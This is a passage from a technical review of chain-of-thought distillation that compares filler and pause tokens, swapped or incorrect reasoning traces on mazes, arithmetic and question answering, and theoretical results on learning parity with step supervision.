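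One of their experiments counts against the idea that important tokens receive too little weight. They doubled the weight of those tokens on the object-tracking task, without chunking, and accuracy barely changed. It went from 37.3% to 36.9% for GPT-2 and from 41.8% to 42.2% for a larger GPT-2 model. In the arithmetic sample, chunking had raised the share of important tokens from 8.9% to 12.2%, while doubling their weight would have raised it to about 16%. If chunking helped by increasing these tokens' share of the loss, doubling their weight should have helped at least as much.

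The study also does not establish that long rationales are worse than none. Its main comparison lists the same scores for label-only and ordinary reasoning-first training in all 14 combinations of student and task, which is almost certainly a copying error.

The two arguments about dilution could both be right, since they concern different tokens. Dilution may help when it reduces the weight of a label the student is about to memorise, but may hurt when it reduces the weight of a difficult calculation the student has not learned yet. Chen and colleagues' mixed results with shorter rationales are consistent with this. Removing routine wording raised the smaller GPT-2 student's accuracy from 37.3% to 43.1%, but lowered the larger student's from 41.8% to 36.9%. They attribute the larger student's decline to overfitting, because the short rationales contained less information. This explanation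 matches the regularisation view's prediction that longer text protects against overfitting.

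## Is the student only using extra tokens to compute?

Extra tokens give a model more room to compute, but this seems to explain only a small part of what distilled students gain. It can't explain any of the gain when students answer before reasoning, though it may explain part of it when they reason first. Small models rarely benefit much from filler tokens unless their training also includes the reasoning steps.

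### Parallel work and serial work

Almost all current language models are transformers, which use as much computation on an easy token as on a hard one. At each layer, a token's state can depend on what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones.

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes this computation in terms of width and depth. If a question has $K$ tokens and the model has $L$ layers, the answer comes from $K$ parallel calculations in each layer and $L$ layers in sequence. Putting $M$ filler tokens before the answer raises the width to $K+M$ but leaves the depth at $L$. If the model instead writes $M$ tokens of its own, the depth grows to roughly $M \times L$, which is about 860 layers in sequence for a 24-layer model that writes a 36-token rationale.

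The difference comes from the information each token can carry. A generated token depends on the result of a full pass through the layers, and it becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. A filler token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer.

Filler can therefore help with parallel work, where no part needs the result of another, such as adding many separate pairs of numbers. But in serial work, such as starting with 7, doubling it, subtracting 3 and so on, each step needs the previous result. A model can do a few such steps inside its layers, but for a long chain it generally has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

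Theory supports this division. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if the amount of filler can grow as any fixed power of the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of models that run their layers repeatedly, also concludes that filler adds workspace, while repeating layers adds sequential depth.

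However, London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that filler tokens enlarge the set of problems a transformer can solve when its calculations have a fixed precision. These theorems are about what a model could compute with suitable parameters, and don't guarantee that training will find those parameters.

### Filler in place of a rationale

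Wadhwa and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They replaced the rationale before the label with a fixed number of symbols that stand for an unknown word, and trained GPT-2 on the result. Accuracy improved, sometimes substantially, but levelled off at about 11 symbols and eventually declined as more were added. No number of symbols made this student outperform one trained on rationales.

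So filler tokens may produce some of the gain from reasoning before answering, but the rationales also contributed something that filler could not. Length does not explain the difference, because filler stopped helping well before it reached 36 tokens, the average length of a rationale.

It is less certain that the improvement came from computing at test time, because the symbols also changed training. For instance, if the loss included them, the label made up a smaller share of it. Removing the symbols at test time would show whether the gain survives without them. But a student that has always had filler may do badly without it, as Goyal and colleagues found with their own models, so only a gain that survived would be easy to interpret.

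### Pause tokens in pretraining and fine-tuning

The idea for this test came from the same work by Goyal and colleagues, who called their filler "pause tokens". They pretrained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with or without pauses inserted at random. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 0, 10 or 50 pauses after each question. They left the pauses out of the loss, so the models did not have to learn to predict them.

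With pauses at both stages, the larger model beat its ordinary counterpart on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K its score rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

Adding pauses only during fine-tuning helped much less. About five tasks showed smaller gains, and the others, including GSM8K, showed none or got worse. This result is more relevant to distillation, because students are normally pretrained without pauses. It may slightly overstate the benefit of pauses, since Goyal and colleagues reported the better of the two pause lengths for each task.

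They also pretrained a model with pauses, then fine-tuned and tested it without them, and it showed clear gains on only two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having pauses at test time, which is good evidence that a language model can learn to compute with filler. The useful number of pauses was limited here too. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest with 10 pauses and fell back to the baseline with 50.

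### What a model needs in order to use filler

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task whose steps can be done in parallel. The model receives a list of numbers such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both columns. A transformer can use one filler token to add 75 and 22 column by column, giving 97, and then check in the next layer whether the list contains 13. It can check every other pair in the same way at the same time.

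A 34-million-parameter model trained from scratch on 10 million examples scored 100% on lists of 12 numbers with dots before the answer. When trained to answer immediately, the model scored 66%, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

But the model learned to use the dots only with certain training data. In the successful runs, half of the training examples had dots and the other half had the sums of the pairs written out. When every example had dots, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots.

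Pfau and colleagues also trained models on serial worked solutions, which check the second column only if the first comes to zero. In eight of nine runs, this training failed to make the dots useful. In the ninth, the model still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them.

This matters for distillation because a teacher's rationale is usually serial, with each sentence building on the one before. If the result carries over to larger, pretrained students, training on such text would be a poor way to teach them to use their tokens as filler.

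London and Kanade had the same difficulty when they trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Without extra supervision, the models never did better than chance, with or without pauses. The models with pauses succeeded only when they also learned to predict an intermediate result at each pause. At the fifth pause, for example, they learned to predict whether the string had at least five ones. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a more gradual method, in which training starts with all the reasoning tokens and replaces them with padding in stages, first half of them and then three-quarters. In each case, the filler becomes useful because the model has learned from intermediate results.

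### Newer results on filler in fine-tuning

In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with contentless tokens or written reasoning. On OpenBookQA, it scored 37.2% with neither, 37.2% with contentless tokens and 42.0% with reasoning. On GSM8K, the scores were 6.3%, 4.5% and 18.7%, in the same order. They suggest that contentless tokens didn't help because a single repeated token gets conflicting training signals from the many places where it appears.

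In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (2024), a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 32 trained pauses scored 22.4% on GSM8K, against 21.4% for the original model, a difference of only 13 problems.

In the most recent fine-tuning study, *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) added pauses to written solutions instead of replacing the solutions with pauses. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics or programming, always with the same number of pauses.

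| Where the pauses went | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Before the response | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random places in the response | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Between steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |

If the model only needed extra tokens to compute, we would expect pauses before the response to help with mathematics, but they didn't. Pauses between steps did better, but the mathematics gain is fragile because most of the average improvement across five tests comes from AMC23, where the model solved four more of the 40 problems.

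Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to pauses protecting what a model already knows during further training. In a small artificial experiment, they trained a model on one set of number sequences and then on another. With pauses inserted in the second stage, the model's loss on the first set was about 1.5, compared with about 6 without them, and it learned the second set equally well. A gain from filler therefore does not necessarily come from extra computation.

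### Large models can use filler without training

Researchers in 2023 found that commercial models did not benefit from filler at test time, but some of today's large models do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer, and gave the models five examples in the same format. On short chains of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains flattened as the filler got longer, and accuracy fell when it was very long.

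Each value in these equations depends on the one before, but the chains are short enough for the model to compute within its layers. Brauer and colleagues read intermediate values from the models' internal states. With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, but across many token positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to have spread a single pass over more tokens, without giving the model the longer sequence of steps that writing out its reasoning allows.

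DeepSeek V3 is hundreds of times larger than the students that Wadhwa and colleagues trained, so this may not apply to them. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models tended to benefit from untrained filler on multiple-choice questions, although the best filler symbol and the best number of symbols differed between models. Using more than 64 symbols severely harmed most of the models.

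The choice of filler can greatly affect accuracy, even in a large model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 1.5 points on four-digit multiplication with Fibonacci numbers as filler, but fell from about 91% to almost zero with the names of animals or fruits. Irrelevant words can evidently push a model into a different kind of response. A bad choice of filler could therefore hide a real benefit from extra computation, which makes filler an imperfect test.

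### Separating the ingredients on word problems

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring how much each factor contributes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on grade-school word problems and tested it on GSM8K. For some versions, they removed the written reasoning from the training data step by step, until the model no longer wrote any.

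| Training data | Before the answer, the model has | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Nothing | 16.5 |
| Labels only | Six pauses | 16.4 |
| Steps, gradually removed | Nothing | 21.6 |
| Steps, gradually replaced | Six pauses | 24.1 |
| Steps, gradually replaced | Six fed-back states | 34.1 |
| Steps, kept throughout | Written reasoning | 42.9 |

A fed-back state is the model's final internal state, used as the next input without being turned into a word. Like a written token, it lets each pass build on the result of the previous one, so it adds serial computation.

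Written reasoning raised accuracy by 26.4 points over training on labels alone. Training on the steps but answering immediately gave 5.1 of those points. Adding pauses gave another 2.5, and replacing the pauses with fed-back states gave 10.0 more. The remaining 8.8 points came from reasoning in words instead of fed-back states. Extra tokens alone therefore supplied about a tenth of the gain, and they didn't help when the model had trained only on labels.

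The written reasoning averaged about 25 tokens, so a test with six pauses may understate what filler could do. However, results levelled off in other experiments, which suggests that more pauses would not have closed the gap. The model with fed-back states also depended on how it was trained. Without training that gradually removed the written steps, it scored 14.4%, below the model trained on labels alone, so GPT-2 did not benefit from the capacity for serial computation until it had learned the steps.

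On ProsQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, extra tokens hardly mattered. A model trained on reasoning steps that then answered immediately scored 95.5%, and adding pauses raised this only to 96.6%. The model that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5%, barely above the 76.7% of a model trained only on labels. Most of the benefit of the steps on these puzzles was already in the model's parameters. On GSM8K, however, the model gained most when each pass could use the previous pass's result.

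## Does the trace have to be correct, or even about the same problem?

A trace sometimes helps even if it is incorrect or about a different problem. Small models trained from scratch to solve mazes did slightly better with traces from the wrong mazes than with correct ones, and both groups did far better than models trained only on solutions. But on synthetic arithmetic problems, traces from other problems were worse than no trace. On question answering, the best kind of training varied by dataset. Irrelevant traces seem to help only when training on labels alone fails to teach something the student could have learned, but this explanation is a conjecture.

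The three main studies keep the final answers correct and corrupt only the traces. They use tasks where a program can check the steps, so the researchers know exactly how wrong each trace is.

### Mazes and the A* algorithm

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The model receives the start, the goal and the walls, and must write a plan, a sequence of moves. A plan is correct if every move leads from a free cell to a free neighbouring cell and the last move reaches the goal.

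The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so the teacher here is a program and not a larger model. For each cell $n$ that it finds, A* calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number still to go. The estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* keeps an "open list" of cells it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest $f$ and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal.

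Suppose the start is at (2,3) and the goal at (5,7). The neighbour at (3,3) is one step from the start and an estimated six from the goal, so its $f$ is 7. The neighbour at (1,3) is also one step from the start but an estimated eight from the goal, so its $f$ is 9, and A\* explores (3,3) first. The trace contains the line "create 3 3 c1 c6" when A\* adds this cell to the open list, and "close 3 3 c1 c6" when it explores it. Stechly and colleagues took this format from *Beyond A\** (2024), an earlier study of models trained on search traces.

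In the swapped-trace data, each maze keeps its correct plan but is paired with the trace from another maze, whose walls, start and goal are different. Each swapped trace is well formed and would be correct for its original maze.

The students had 380 million parameters and no pretraining. They trained on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. On new mazes of this kind, the student trained only on solutions solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, even though it never wrote a valid trace.

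This is a serious problem for procedure imitation. The student kept the whole gain even though it had never seen a search of the maze it was given, so it can't have learned to search by copying one.

### Why swapped traces can beat correct ones

Swapped traces had a much larger advantage on cave-style mazes, which have loops and open spaces. Stechly and colleagues trained more models on 500,000 mazes with walls in a random 30% to 50% of the cells, and tested them on five kinds of maze.

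| Test mazes | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random walls, as in training | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Caves dug by a random walk | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Wilson | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (no loops, many short dead ends) | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 19.9 | 29.0 |

The result held with different starting parameters. The swapped-trace student again scored higher on all five kinds of maze, with 86.8% against 64.9% on mazes like those in training. Randomly reassigning the traces a second time also changed the result little.

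The swapped-trace student may have done better because its traces had fewer errors. It would be odd if irrelevant information were more useful than relevant information. Across the test sets, 31% of the correct-trace student's traces were malformed, compared with 4% of the swapped-trace student's. A student can still produce a correct plan after a malformed trace, but it is less likely to do so if it goes wrong partway through a long one.

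Correct traces are hard to write in open mazes because A* may explore many cells there. In a related test by Stechly and colleagues, a student trained on correct Wilson traces solved five of 100 very easy grids where the start and goal were in open space. Many of its traces ran past the 32,000-token limit before reaching a plan. A swapped-trace student doesn't have to fit its trace to the maze, so it can write a typical one every time. Some of its advantage over the correct-trace student may therefore come from avoiding these failures.

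### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Irrelevant traces can do harm when they are mixed with correct ones. When Stechly and colleagues trained students on 50,000 Wilson mazes and varied the share of swapped traces, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the traces were all correct or all swapped. Students with a quarter, a half and three-quarters of their traces swapped scored 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0%. Stechly and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A student trained on mixed traces has no way to determine whether the trace is reliable when it writes the plan.

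The curve calls for some caution because an earlier version of the study, also with 50,000 mazes, reported only 50.1% for correct traces and 51.6% for swapped ones, both lower than the scores for all three mixtures. Changes in the training set-up evidently moved these scores by at least as much as the dip in the middle of the curve.

The mixed students also improved a great deal when Stechly and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on mazes rose from 60.0% to 91.2% for the student with three-quarters of its traces swapped, but only from 64.7% to 82.5% for the one with a quarter swapped. Although the first student got better at mazes, the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 30.3% to 13.2%.

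Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, had found a similar dip with addition. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on worked solutions for adding numbers of up to ten digits and deleted lines at random. Accuracy fell to 60% when every solution was missing about 75% of its lines, but recovered to 91% when they deleted all the lines, leaving only the answer. They suggest that the partly deleted solutions were worst because each had a different form.

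### Random errors can average out

Havrilla and Iyer also replaced random digits in the worked solutions. The student still learned addition perfectly when 70% of the digits in every solution were corrupt, and failed only at 90%. The student could probably recover the correct trace from many corrupt ones, in which case this result is not further evidence that traces need not be correct.

Suppose a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine. If 70% of digits are corrupted, the right digit still appears 30% of the time in a given place, and each wrong one appears about 8% of the time. A student that always writes the most probable digit will write the correct solution, even though it has seen almost no correct solutions. At 90%, where the student failed, the right digit and each wrong one appear 10% of the time, so there is nothing left to learn. Havrilla and Iyer propose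 another explanation, which may also be true: the student checks each step against several earlier ones.

Errors that carried forward into later steps did more damage than isolated ones, even at lower rates.

A student can't recover a correct trace from swapped examples, however many it sees, because they contain no information about how to search the maze it has been given. The maze result is therefore much stronger evidence that a trace can help without being correct than the addition result is.

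### Arithmetic problems with known steps

Puduppully and colleagues tried the same swap on iGSM, a synthetic version of grade-school word problems. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a salt marsh. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

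All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that 23 is subtracted until the result is below 23. The solution has five steps:

1. A manatee has 18 ilea.
2. A salt marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees.
3. A manatee has 21 salivary glands.
4. A manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16.
5. A salt marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which don't affect the answer. Each problem has a dependency graph, with a point for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those calculated from it. To solve the problem, a student has to find the quantities the answer depends on and calculate them in an order that follows the arrows. A program can also use the graph to check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities.

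The students were GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. The shuffled versions are explained below.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 8 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
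| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 66.4 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 84.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A student that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero makes every later product zero. Scores of 16% to 18% are therefore hardly better than a student could get without knowing anything about the problem.

In distribution, the student trained on swapped traces scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% scored by the student trained without traces. Both scores are high partly because more than half the test problems need five operations or fewer, and both students could solve nearly all of these without any useful text. On problems with ten operations, the student without traces scored 58.2% and the swapped-trace student 36.6%. A second training run with swapped traces gave similar results. So on iGSM, students trained on swapped traces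 did worse than the student trained on none, and correct traces were necessary for all but the shorter problems.

### What a student writes when the trace is irrelevant

Two of the swapped-trace student's printed outputs help explain why its traces were useless. One problem was about a shark's bones and the other about animals in a zoo enclosure. For both, the student wrote the same three steps about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the letters it used as names and setting every quantity to 0. It then answered both problems correctly.

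This is what we should expect. With $q$ for the problem, $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer, swapping makes $r$ independent of $q$. A perfectly trained student would then have

$$p(r \mid q) = p(r), \qquad p(a \mid q, r) = p(a \mid q)$$

The first equation means the student's most probable trace is the same for every problem. Puduppully and colleagues had the student pick the most probable token each time, so it wrote its stock trace about peas. The second equation means the student should ignore the trace and answer from the problem alone, as a student trained without traces does. A swapped trace is therefore close to filler at test time. In experiments by Pfau, Hao and their colleagues, filler rarely helped small models unless training had also included useful steps.

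Puduppully and colleagues also tried swapping traces only between problems with the same number of operations, so that harder problems came with longer traces. The student scored 81.4% in distribution and 17.1% at 23 operations, almost the same as before. If the student had only needed more tokens for harder problems, it should have done better with this version.

### Shuffling only the beginning

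The shuffled traces in the table belong to the right problem. Puduppully and colleagues took the first 10% or 30% of the sentences in each trace and put their tokens in random order. Because they rounded to whole sentences, the 10% version shuffled about 21% of the tokens and the 30% version about 29%. In the manatee problem, the 30% version turns the first two steps into an unreadable block and leaves the other three unchanged.

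None of the traces these students produced passed the checker, but the students trained with 10% shuffled were as accurate as those trained on correct traces. The two-point lead at 23 operations is not meaningful, because two runs with correct traces differed by ten points there. At 15 and 20 operations, even the student trained with 30% shuffled was far more accurate than one trained without traces.

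So a trace can be invalid from its first line and still be very useful. But this is weaker evidence against procedure imitation than the maze swap. The shuffled block still contains the right names and values, which later steps can use. The student also has to work out only the first few steps without readable text, and the student without traces shows that a model of this size can handle about five operations that way. The remaining steps are in order and about the right problem.

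The benefit disappeared as the shuffled part grew. With half of the sentences shuffled, accuracy was 42.9% at 15 operations and 15.0% at 23. With three-quarters shuffled, it was 0.6% at 15 operations and zero from 20 onwards, where the student usually failed to stop writing. Scores below the 15% floor reflect that failure, not an inability to calculate. Wadhwa and colleagues' reasoning-first students collapsed in much the same way.

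### Question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained students to answer questions about a given text. This is closer to ordinary distillation, although they used a set of rules to generate the traces. One question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while also working for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. Its trace first classifies the relation between the two periods as "during", then quotes the relevant fact, that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

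In an incorrect trace, the relation and the quoted fact are wrong, but the final answer is correct. A Llama student trained on such traces quoted a fact about an air force college in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

The table shows per cent accuracy on the three datasets: CoTemp (questions like this one), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles).

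| Dataset | Student | Label-only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama, 1 billion | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama, 8 billion | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama, 1 billion | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
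| bAbI | Llama, 1 billion | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The two small students did best on CoTemp when trained on incorrect traces, on MARCO when trained on correct traces, and on bAbI when trained on labels alone. Bhambri and colleagues reasonably conclude that correct traces do not reliably improve answers. They suggest that students learn the structure of the traces and ignore their meaning.

But the table can't show that incorrect traces preserve the benefit of correct ones, because the correct ones gave hardly any benefit. Correct traces clearly beat label-only training in just one of the seven rows, for Qwen3 on MARCO. Incorrect traces gave about three-quarters of that gain. Even this row is doubtful, because with label-only training Qwen3 scored 3.4% on MARCO while Llama scored 33.4%. Qwen3's score may be low more because of how it phrased its answers than because the answers were wrong.

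Correct traces may have lowered accuracy on CoTemp because the students could not write them reliably. The Qwen3 student trained on correct traces named the right relation only 47% of the time, and the Llama student 39%. A student that has learned to rely on its trace will carry such mistakes into its answer, as Chen and colleagues argued about reasoning-first training. A student trained only on incorrect traces would do better to rely on the text instead. This would explain why incorrect traces led to higher accuracy on CoTemp, even if they taught the student nothing.

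The incorrect traces are also more relevant than swapped ones, since they quote from the right text. On MARCO, students trained on incorrect traces found the right passage more often than students trained on correct ones (52.5% versus 40.6% for Qwen3). That should not happen if every incorrect trace pointed to a wrong passage. Either the scoring gave credit for partly correct passages, or some of the traces were less wrong than intended.

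### Why swapped traces help in mazes but not in arithmetic

The conflict between the maze and iGSM results is harder to explain. In both experiments, small students trained from scratch on well-formed traces from the wrong problems. Compared with students trained only on solutions, they gained 73 points in mazes and lost six in iGSM.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes differ in structure but stay within the same grid, while harder iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. This may explain why swapped-trace students cope with new kinds of maze but not with longer arithmetic problems. It doesn't explain the in-distribution results, where swapped traces helped in one task and hurt in the other.

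In a less prominent but more informative experiment from the maze study, Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written out in English.

| Test mazes | Label-only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
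| Caves dug by a random walk | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Swapped traces gave this student no benefit over label-only training on Wilson mazes. Fine-tuning on swapped traces raised accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0%, which Stechly and colleagues present as a sign that their findings can extend to pretrained models, but label-only training raised it to 99.7%. On depth-first mazes, correct traces added 21 points and swapped traces again added nothing. With this student, the maze results look much more like the iGSM results.

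The effect of the swap therefore varies even within mazes. The large benefit appeared where students started from random parameters and label-only training reached 10%. The two experiments also differ in model size, the wording of the traces and how much of the model the training adjusted, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Stechly and colleagues note that Qwen3's earlier training may have included maze problems, in which case it only needed to learn the answer format.

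### Was the label-only baseline too weak?

Other work suggests that the 10% reflects a failure of training rather than the difficulty of answering without a trace. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained 8-million-parameter models on 100,000 mazes and their solutions, with no search traces. With ordinary next-token training, the model found the path in 18.8% of 30-by-30 mazes generated by depth-first search. When they instead hid random parts of the text and trained a model of the same size to predict all the missing parts at once, it solved 93.8%.

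On mazes with random walls, a model trained without traces solved 85.5%, while a 175-million-parameter model trained on A* traces solved 70.2%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, however, training on traces helped more than making the model bigger. *Beyond A\** reports that a solution-only model with 747 million parameters did slightly worse on average than a trace-trained model with 175 million.

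So a small model can solve these mazes without writing out a search first, but ordinary training on solutions often fails to teach it to do this. Nolte and colleagues argue that next-token training encourages short-sighted shortcuts. Given the first part of a correct path, a student model can often predict the next move by continuing along the corridor, without having learned how to choose a direction at a junction.

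A weak baseline can't be the whole explanation, because label-only training also did badly on the longer iGSM problems, and swapped traces didn't help there. The form of the answer may account for the difference. A maze plan is a sequence of moves, and the student can use the earlier moves when it chooses the next, so it can compute serially even without a trace. An iGSM answer is a single number, so a student that gets nothing useful from its trace has to do every calculation inside its layers, and 15 operations are too many.

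On this view, label-only students failed at mazes because they didn't learn a computation they were capable of, and failed on long iGSM problems because they weren't capable of the computation required. Irrelevant traces might help students learn, but they can't supply intermediate results. This explanation fits the main results, including those for Qwen3-8B, which easily learned mazes from solutions alone. It is still a conjecture, because no experiment here varied only the form of the answer and kept the rest of the task fixed.

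### What could a trace from the wrong maze teach?

A swapped A* trace still contains a good deal of information about grids. Every new cell is next to the one A* has just explored, is one step farther from the start, and has an estimated distance to the goal that differs by one. A student that starts from random parameters has to learn that (3,3) is next to (4,3), and a long trace gives it far more practice at this than a short plan does. This practice would be an extra training signal. Qwen3-8B already knew how numbers are ordered, so it had less to gain.

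*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) offers some indirect support for this idea. It reports that models got better at finding shortest paths in problems larger than those in training when they also practised writing out maze searches. In control tests with arithmetic and text strings, an unrelated second task did not help. But each maze search was for the maze the model had been given, so the model could learn how to search as well as how the grid works.

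Swapped iGSM traces should offer something similar, because their arithmetic is correct, but the iGSM students may already have had enough practice without them. They trained on about 51 million problems, with 512 new ones at each of 100,000 steps. The maze students trained for 250,000 steps on 500,000 mazes. If the batch size was still eight, as in the earlier version of the study, they saw only two million examples, counting repeats. But more training alone might not have been enough for the label-only maze students. Nolte and colleagues went through their 100,000 mazes up to 3,000 times, and ordinary next-token training still reached only 18.8%.

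Consistent format doesn't explain the conflict either. It may explain why fully swapped traces beat mixtures in mazes, but the swapped iGSM traces were just as consistent and made students worse.

Extra computation is harder to rule out. Maze traces are very long, so a swapped-trace student does many more forward passes before it starts its plan than an iGSM student does before its answer. Putting the swapped trace after the plan would test whether this matters. If the student still solved about 80% of the mazes, the benefit would have come from training on the text. If it fell back towards 10%, the student would have needed the tokens at test time. Replacing the swapped traces with equally long filler would also help, because it would keep the extra computation but remove the trace text.

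### How researchers have interpreted the results

Subbarao Kambhampati is an author of all three studies, and the maze result is now leading evidence against treating traces as reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati calls traces "mumblings" and compares them to muttering to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter, though related ones may help. The iGSM study, which came out two months later, shows a limit to that view. The words made no difference on problems of up to about five operations, but they added nearly 80 points at 15 operations.

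In the same Quanta Magazine article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed sceptical papers from the summer of 2025. His specific objection, that a quirk of now-obsolete models had caused the results, was to a study by Apple researchers. It doesn't apply to the maze experiment, in which the researchers trained the models themselves. A more relevant caution, accepted by everyone Quanta interviewed, is that negative findings about smaller models may not hold for the newest large ones. In the maze study itself, the benefit of swapped traces disappeared when the student was a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters instead of a 380-million-parameter one trained from scratch.

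## Why can supervision on the steps make a task learnable?

Several theorems show that, for some tasks, a student trained only on labels has almost no chance of finding the rule, while one also trained on correct steps finds it quickly. The labels often contain enough information already, but the steps split one pattern that is very hard to detect into many easy ones. These theorems are the best theoretical case for procedure imitation, and a related theory supports the extra training signal explanation. However, none of this work shows that a pretrained student gains on commonsense questions for the same reason.

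### Parity on an eight-bit string

The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In the version most of the theorems use, only the bits at certain positions matter, and the student has to learn from examples which ones. Suppose positions 1, 3, 6 and 7 matter.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
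| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it count? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The label for the string 10110010 is 1, because the positions that count contain three ones, an odd number. The student is never told which positions those are. Label-only training gives it the string followed by 1. Training with steps gives it the string followed by the running parity of those positions, 11000011, whose last bit is the label.

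Of the 256 possible strings, 128 begin with 1, and exactly half of those have the label 1. The same is true of every other position, so no single bit helps to predict the label. Pairs and triples of bits don't help either, so even a student that has found three of the four positions is right only half the time, no better than guessing. Gradient training works through small changes that each lower the loss a little, and here almost nothing short of the full solution lowers it.

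Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use an earlier theorem to make this precise. Any two different sets of positions give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever set is correct. If there are $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible sets and $F$ bounds the size of the model's own gradient, then the variance of the training gradient across those sets satisfies

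$$\text{Var} \le \frac{F^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

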